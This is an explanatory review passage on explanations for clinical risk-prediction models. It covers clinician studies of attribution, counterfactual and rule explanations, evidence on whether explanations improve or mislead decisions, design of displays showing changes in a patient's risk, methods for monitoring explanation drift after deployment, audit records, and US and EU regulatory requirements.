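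The participants were 39 nurses and physicians from two US health systems. Each worked through five synthetic high-risk cases based on real patients and saw all three explanations in random order. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to +2. They also ranked the five features they thought best indicated the patient's risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation.

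| Average result | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the clinician's own ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions ranked first on every measure, but the differences were modest. When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end, only the difference in self-reported influence was still statistically significant. Forty-six percent of participants wanted to see several types together.

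The first three rows are self-reports. The last row records a change in behaviour, but the rankings had no right answer, so a change could have been for better or worse. An expert also considered every case high-risk, so the study could not show whether any explanation helps clinicians reject a false alarm.

The time-based explanations named the hour of a reading, but none explained a change since an earlier prediction. A clinician could also easily mistake the counterfactual example, which describes the model, for advice. One of its changes was a lower share of delivered oxygen, which would reduce the predicted risk but could be dangerous for a patient who needs the oxygen.

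### Drawing years of records

A primary care record may cover decades, which is too long for an hourly grid. In *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026) drew each patient's history as a chain of visits. Each dot is a diagnosis or prescription, dots from the same visit are stacked, and lines between visits show how many days passed. The colour of each part shows its percentage influence on the predicted risk of a hip replacement within five years.

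Four methods were used to colour the chain. Grad-CAM uses gradients to find visits that raised the risk. A second version also includes visits that lowered it, but doesn't show which visits raised the risk and which lowered it. Fm-act colours visits by how strongly they activate patterns the network has learned, and edge-act colours the lines between events instead of the visits.

Seven clinicians each looked at five patients and voted for the easiest graph for each one. Fm-act got 15 of the 35 votes, and the unsigned version of Grad-CAM got one. Satisfaction fell as the histories grew longer. Six of the seven clinicians said the graphs helped them understand the model at least slightly. Only two found the graphs useful for clinical decisions, while three were neutral and two called them somewhat useless. The feedback suggested that the graphs were too crowded for a primary care appointment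 and that a summary of the main factors would be more practical.

The favourite also did badly in a technical check. When Hancox and colleagues added random noise to the network's weights, the version of fm-act shown in their example barely changed, with an average difference of 0.03, compared with 15.89 for one version of edge-act. A map that stays the same when the model changes gives little information about the model. They caution that the result depends on the type and amount of noise, but it shows why a vote for the easiest picture is not enough to decide which picture to use.

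Showing influence as percentages can also make a visit look alarming in a low-risk patient's record. The example patient's predicted risk was only 3.6%, but the influence percentages still add up to 100%.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Controlled studies have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, counted 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

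*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to use time-stamped explanations. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The explanations referred to particular blood glucose readings and insulin doses from recent days. The researchers measured error as the difference from the dose three specialists had agreed on.

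| Help | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The full system significantly reduced the error compared with no help, mostly among junior clinicians. Adding the explanation reduced the error further, but not by a statistically significant amount, although confidence rose again. The clinicians saw the same cases under each condition, at least a week apart, and the conditions always came in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In a separate test on ten cases, He and colleagues swapped the explanations for faulty ones without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for juniors.

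*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public on photographs of skin. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others also saw a heatmap of the image, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases without AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it.

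In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT account of the published version, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that gains were 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, but that the difference was not significant. The written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

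Members of the public, who had the easier task of telling melanoma from a harmless mole, were more easily misled. With a written explanation, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, it rose by 8.6 and fell by 14.6. Experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better, but not when they saw it before forming their own view. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians deferred more to the AI when its suggestion came first, particularly with written explanations. This is a concern for monitoring models because their alerts often reach doctors before they have examined the patient.

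Several other studies point to the same risk:

- Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomised 111 medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant gain over no explanation.
- In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians agreed with a system that predicted the need for hospital care 86% of the time on average, and relied on it too much even when it was wrong. The more experienced clinicians agreed more often, although the wrong cases also seemed harder to judge.
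- Twenty-seven radiologists, in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This measures the pull of a wrong suggestion, not the effect of explaining it.

However, the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a clinician study in which explanations helped people both to accept correct advice and to reject incorrect advice. Only six of 51 medical imaging studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* explicitly tested safety, for instance by including wrong predictions. Two found that explanations made decisions safer, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In both studies that found a benefit,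 the researchers had designed the explanations to counter over-reliance.

Clinicians' acceptance of a model's advice is a particularly poor measure of whether they make good decisions. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or the result alone. This is useful when the advice is right, but dangerous if it leads clinicians to follow wrong advice.

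None of these experiments tested whether explaining a change in risk improves decisions. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians could step through a patient's stay in four-hour intervals and see SHAP explanations of treatment advice for sepsis. But the study examined how explanations affected acceptance of the advice at one chosen time, not whether explaining what had changed led to better treatment.

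### What to put on the screen

Without direct evidence, designers have to combine what clinicians ask for with what is known about how attributions behave. The first decision is which earlier time to compare the current prediction with. On a ward, the last shift handover is a sensible default because its time is known and many of the staff share it. The display should show that time in the heading and let users choose another. After an alert, the default should switch to the comparison time the alert used.

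The first screen could show three to five items, since 77% of participants in the study by Brown and colleagues preferred the few most important features to a full list. An extra line could show the combined effect of the remaining items, so that the numbers add up to the displayed change. Clinicians who want more detail could open a second layer, like the dashboard in *A machine learning framework for interpretable predictions in patient pathways*, which shows the most influential indicators and then details of selected ones. Jung et al. (2026) found that physicians and intensive-care nurses need different information, so the second layer could depend on the user's role.

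Each item should show the measured value as well as its attribution. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* asked for normal ranges and a more dynamic view of measurements over time. The time beside a value should be when staff took the sample, not the hour of the cell it was copied into. A hollow dot could mark a value carried forward, and "not measured" should replace any average that the software inserted.

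Hiding such values is riskier. He and colleagues added a constraint that stops their explanations from overemphasizing missing records. The resulting list makes more sense to a doctor, but the doctor needs to know if the model relies heavily on a missing test.

A ranked list also has no way to show that a reason has gone away. An item simply drops off, and the reader cannot tell why. Keeping it in grey until the next handover, with a short note, would solve this:

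| Why lactate left the list | Note on the display |
|---|---|
| A new result is normal | "1.4 at 08:00, no longer raises the risk" |
| The old result left the lookback window | "Last result expired, test not repeated" |
| Other items now have larger effects | "Still raises the risk, now sixth" |

Only the first note is good news about the patient.

### A patient who gets worse overnight

Suppose a man is recovering from bowel surgery, and a model estimates his risk of needing intensive care within a day. The model uses only the latest value of each measurement. It estimates his risk at 12% at the 20:00 handover and 46% at 04:00. Staff give him fluids and antibiotics at 04:30, and by 09:00 the estimate is 24%.

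The top line of the display reads: "24%, up 12 points since 20:00, down 22 since 04:00." Below it, a line graph shows the risk through the night, with a small mark at 04:30 for the treatment. A table gives the reasons:

| | 20:00 to 04:00 | 04:00 to 09:00 | Since 20:00 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | +14 | −12 | +2 | 112 at 08:50 |
| Breathing rate | +9 | −7 | +2 | 20 at 08:50 |
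| Lactate | +8 | 0 | +8 | 3.4 at 03:40, not repeated |
| Everything else | +3 | −3 | 0 | |
| Total | +34 | −22 | +12 | |

The columns add up across the night because the software subtracts complete attributions with a fixed baseline. Tapping a row opens the patient's readings. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) describes VBridge, a tool that links explanations to patient records in this way. Feedback from its case studies suggested that the link helps clinicians interpret predictions.

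A doctor who arrives at 09:00 can see that the patient has improved since 04:00 but is still at twice last night's risk. Most of the remaining increase comes from a lactate result more than five hours old, so the doctor would naturally consider repeating the test.

The same display could mislead that doctor. Because the treatment mark sits just before the fall in risk, the doctor may conclude that the fluids and antibiotics worked. They may have, but the model's estimate fell only because the patient's blood pressure and breathing improved. If staff had also started norepinephrine, the blood pressure of 112 might depend on the drug, and the −12 would make a patient who still needs support look recovered. The display should name any drug that is raising blood pressure beside the reading.

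A line reading "Everything else: 0" could hide large effects that cancel out, unless a rule moves any large item onto the main list. Showing decreases in green may also draw attention to the −22 first and distract from the +12.

The zero for lactate is probably the easiest entry to misread. It means the model's input has not changed since 04:00, but a tired reader could conclude that the patient's lactate is stable. Nobody has measured it since before the treatment.

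## Monitoring and recording explanations after deployment

Attributions explain single predictions, but tracking them over months also shows how a model behaves over time. For example, lactate might account for a fifth of the average sepsis score in January and a twentieth in June. Such a shift in a deployed model's attributions is called explanation drift, and it can happen without ward staff noticing. It can result from different patients, changes in practice or coding, a broken data feed or an altered model, and each cause calls for a different response.

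### An emergency department in the pandemic

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift and detect emergent health risks*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) studied the arrival of COVID-19 at Southampton General Hospital in England, using a model that predicts at triage whether an emergency patient will be admitted. They trained the model on 40,309 attendances, starting in April 2019. They then tested it on 37,367 later attendances before the first national lockdown and 4,726 after the lockdown began.

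For each attendance, they divided each input's absolute SHAP value by the total across all inputs to get its share of the explanation. They then averaged these shares by week. Raw SHAP values would have been misleading because the hospital admitted a larger proportion of patients during the pandemic, which made the values larger overall.

The shares of breathing rate, arrival mode and "triage discriminator", a field with details of the complaint, rose around the lockdown. The shares of the main complaint and the number of other illnesses fell. Several things had changed at once:

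- **Patients:** fewer people walked in with wounds and other injuries, so how a patient arrived said more about how ill they were.
- **Practice:** staff recorded vital signs for a larger proportion of patients.
- **Coding:** the record system had no category for COVID-19 at first. Staff chose vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put the specific symptoms in the discriminator field.

Performance measures showed the change less clearly. The area under the curve fell from 0.856 to 0.826, but not right away. In March 2020, patients and procedures had already changed, yet the weekly values were still within their usual margin of error. Average precision even improved, but only because more patients needed admission.

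This was an easy case because the change was very large and the researchers knew when it had happened. They did not set an alarm threshold in advance. Breathing rate also gained importance in December 2019, possibly because of the flu season, so an alarm might have gone off in an ordinary winter. Shares can also mislead, because when one input's share rises, the others' combined share must fall, even if the model uses those inputs as before.

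Monitoring attributions can't replace checking predictions against outcomes. With a fixed model and baseline, attributions depend only on the inputs. If a new treatment halves deaths among patients with high lactate, lactate's attribution stays the same while the predicted risks become too high. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that worse performance with stable attributions is a sign of concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, but acknowledge that they cannot formally detect such drift.

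Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, show that one performance measure can miss a problem that another detects. They ran an admission model on six years of past records from a hospital in Perth, Australia. Without retraining, the model ranked patients slightly better than in training, with an average area under the curve of 0.875 compared with 0.860. But its forecast of the beds needed was wrong by an average of 7.4 a day, compared with almost zero in training. Retraining every three or six months reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds. The study pooled its SHAP values over all six years, so it can't show whether tracking them would have given a warning of the error.

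### Finding the cause

When attributions shift, a hospital can check the possible causes in this order:

1. **The model.** Run the installed software on a fixed set of stored records and compare the attributions with the saved ones. These patients' data have not changed, so any difference beyond random variation comes from the model version, the processing rules, the baseline or the explanation software.
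2. **The data feed.** Look for a sudden start, missing values, impossible values or a problem limited to one ward or device. If a laboratory starts sending lactate in mg/dL instead of mmol/L, a normal value of 1 becomes 9, and lactate's attribution jumps for every patient tested from that hour on.
3. **Practice and coding.** Compare how often staff order each test and use each code, and ask them what has changed. A new form or protocol often has a known start date.
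4. **The patients.** Compare attributions among similar patients, such as people over 80 who arrived by ambulance. If these are stable while the overall average has moved, the mix of patients has probably changed.
5. **The outcomes.** Check whether predicted risks still match what happens to patients, even if the earlier steps have already found a cause.

The software checks come first because they are quick and a broken feed can produce wrong predictions until somebody repairs it. In Southampton, steps 3 and 4 would both have found something. Stefanowski reports from his work on data streams that examining the data, the model's performance and the explanations together can explain a change more fully than examining each alone.

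### CDLEEDS

Recalculating thousands of explanations to see whether they have changed takes a lot of computation. *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2022) presents CDLEEDS, a method that avoids this by using completeness. If the difference between a patient's prediction and the baseline prediction changes, at least one attribution must have changed too, so CDLEEDS can detect the change without calculating any attributions.

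CDLEEDS sorts incoming cases into groups of similar ones. For each group, it keeps up to 200 recent differences between prediction and baseline, and compares the average of the earlier half with that of the later half. It raises an alarm when the two averages differ significantly in a t-test, at the 1% level in the paper's experiments. For example, if the average difference among older patients with pneumonia rises from 12 to 18 percentage points, the test may trigger an alarm for that group alone.

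The method misses changes that cancel out, such as the earlier model update that left patient A's risk the same but changed the reason for it from urea to creatinine. Testing many groups also makes false alarms likely. If a hospital tests 50 stable groups at the 1% level, it can expect about one false alarm every two rounds of tests.

Haug and colleagues used 11 data streams, including bank marketing, electricity prices and insect sensors. Alarms generally became more frequent after known changes and often occurred in only some of the groups. In a test on four of the streams, the program recalculated a case's SHAP values only after an alarm or when the case moved to another group. This avoided 56% to 96% of the recalculations, with an average error between 0.10 and 0.45. An error of 0.45 could matter for a small attribution, although Haug and colleagues call the errors negligible because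 some attributions were as large as 17.5 or −24.

### Incremental permutation importance

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, turn permutation importance, the measure used earlier to compare model versions, into a running average that the program updates with each new case:

$$\hat\phi_t=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}+\alpha\Big(|h_t(\tilde{x}_t)-y_t|-|h_t(x_t)-y_t|\Big)$$

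Here h<sub>t</sub> is the current model, y<sub>t</sub> is the patient's outcome, and x̃<sub>t</sub> is the patient's record with one feature's value taken from an earlier patient. Suppose the model gives a 70% risk to a patient who later develops sepsis, an error of 0.3. With an earlier patient's lactate value, the risk is 40% and the error is 0.6, so this case contributes the increase in error, 0.3. If α is 0.01 and lactate's importance was 0.10, its importance rises to 0.102.

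α sets how quickly older cases lose weight in the average. Fumagalli and colleagues found values from 0.001 to 0.01 reasonable, which correspond to windows of about 2,000 to 200 cases. At Southampton's average of roughly 200 attendances a day, those windows span about ten days to one day.

This method has no alarm rule, so a hospital would have to set its own limits. It also requires outcomes, which take hours to arrive for an admission model but years for a five-year survival forecast. But it can react to concept drift that SHAP values would miss, because a feature loses importance when it stops helping the model predict outcomes.

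In tests on 20,000 artificial loan applications, the set of important features changed halfway through, and the running importance quickly reflected the change. The choice of replacement values mattered when the features themselves changed. On electricity data, drawing replacement values equally from all past cases distorted the results, while favouring recent cases worked well. *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extends the same updating rule to other explanation methods but reports no experiments.

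### Profile drift detection

A partial dependence profile is a curve that shows how a model's average prediction changes with the value of one feature. To draw it for lactate, a program sets every patient's lactate to 1, averages the predictions, and repeats this for 2, 3 and so on. Dar and Cavus (2024), in *From XAI to MLOps*, compare these curves between batches of data for the model's most important feature. They measure how far apart the curves are, how much their slopes differ, and whether they rise and fall in the same places.

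The alarm thresholds are the differences between the curves for the training and test data. The standard rule raises an alarm only if all three measures exceed their thresholds. For logistic regression, whose curves keep a similar shape, Dar and Cavus dropped the rise-and-fall measure and multiplied the thresholds for the other two by five.

The method's detailed results are mixed, although the abstract says that it outperforms existing ones. On an artificial dataset called Hyperplane, split into 30 batches, it raised no alarm for logistic regression, and average accuracy was 52%, little better than chance. With the other detectors, which triggered retraining, accuracy was between 75% and 83%. On weather data, the method raised 5 alarms for a random forest when the data was split into 10 batches, none with 20 batches, and 22 with 30.

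The algorithm printed in the paper may explain the Hyperplane result. It calculates the curves from the existing model and the new inputs, without using the new outcomes. If only the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, the curves stay the same and the algorithm raises no alarm.

### What a hospital can use now

| Method | What triggers an alarm | Needs outcomes | Tested on hospital data |
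|---|---|---|---|
| CDLEEDS | A significant change in prediction minus baseline among similar cases | No | No |
| Incremental permutation importance | Nothing built in | Yes | No |
| Profile drift detection | Curves that differ more than those for the training and test data | No | No |

None of the three papers tested its method on patient records or in a working hospital, and neither did a more recent one. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* (Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral, 2026) forecasts each new attribution average from earlier ones and scores how far the real value departs from the forecast. In simulated data, attributions shifted markedly while the area under the curve stayed at 0.93 or higher. Because the forecast follows gradual trends, a slow drift over a year could look consistent.

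Weekly averages like those from Southampton are a sensible start because staff can understand and check them. A hospital should keep signed averages as well as shares, since a reversal in a feature's effect can leave its share unchanged. Limits based on at least a full year of data would reduce false alarms from seasonal illness.

### What to record

Monitoring can show that explanations have changed, but investigating a single alert months later requires the exact explanation that staff saw. To reproduce it, the hospital needs what it would keep for comparing two model versions: the inputs as they stood at the time, the model version with its processing rules, the baseline and the risk that staff saw. It also needs:

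| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Imputed values and the rule that produced them | A copied lactate may look like a new test |
| Explanation method, software version and settings | Two valid methods can divide credit differently |
| Random seed | Sampled Shapley values vary between runs |
| The attributions and text on the screen | They show whether the reproduction succeeded |

A seed may not be enough to reproduce an explanation if the software or hardware has changed, so it is safer to store the attributions as well. At four bytes each, the 1,440 attributions for a 48-hour table fill less than 6 kilobytes. Hourly explanations for a ward of 20 patients would take only about one gigabyte a year.

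### When a laboratory corrects a result

Suppose a simple model predicts a risk of 10% when lactate is 1 mmol/L and the breathing rate is 16 breaths per minute. It adds 6 percentage points for each extra mmol/L of lactate and 1 point for each extra breath per minute. If lactate is above 2 mmol/L and the breathing rate is above 22, it adds another 8 points, which the Shapley values split evenly between the two measurements.

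At 02:00, a patient has a breathing rate of 26 and a reported lactate of 4. The predicted risk is 46%, above the alert threshold of 40%, and a doctor starts treatment. At 06:30, the laboratory finds that it had mixed up two samples and corrects the lactate to 1.5.

| | Shown at 02:00 | Recomputed from the corrected record |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +22 | +3 |
| Breathing rate | +14 | +10 |
| Predicted risk | 46% | 23% |

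The correction also changes the attribution for breathing rate, even though the breathing rate was recorded correctly from the start. A reviewer who sees only the corrected record would find no reason for an alert and might conclude that the doctor overreacted. The original inputs show that the doctor responded to the information available at the time.

The correction can also mislead staff that morning. If nothing else has changed, the 07:00 display will show a fall of 23 points, which a doctor could mistake for a response to treatment. A label such as "lactate corrected by laboratory" would prevent that.

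### What US and EU rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer can use such a plan to get advance approval for specified updates to an AI medical device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The guidance also expects manufacturers to tell users about updates, but this information describes the system and does not explain a patient's prediction. A manufacturer could still include a check on attributions in its test plan.

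The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, comes closer to requiring an explanation. Under US law, some software for health professionals does not count as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The guidance recommends describing the inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language, and pointing out missing or unusual patient data. It does not prescribe attributions, and a good explanation does not exempt software that fails another condition. The 2022 version of the guidance listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device.

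The EU AI Act has separate duties for systems that it classes as high-risk:

| Provision | What it requires | Explanation of an individual decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19 and 26: logging | Systems must record events automatically, and providers and users such as hospitals must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months | No |
| Article 13: transparency | Providers must give hospitals instructions that help them interpret the output and describe the system's limits and planned changes | No |
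| Article 86: right to explanation | An affected person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, in some cases |

The logging articles don't list baselines, attributions or random seeds for clinical models, so a log could meet the legal duty and still lack the information needed to reproduce an explanation. Logs kept for only six months would also be gone if a patient complained a year later.

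Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. That list includes emergency patient triage, so Article 86 might cover a tool like the one in Southampton. It does not extend to software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, as many ward monitoring models would be.

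Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The logging and transparency duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so hospitals should check its start date separately.

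None of these texts specifically requires an explanation of how the reasons for a patient's prediction differ between model versions. The US change plans and Article 13 cover changes to the system and its performance. A hospital that wants to know why an update changed a patient's predicted risk, or the reasons for that prediction, would have to ask for this in its contract with the supplier.
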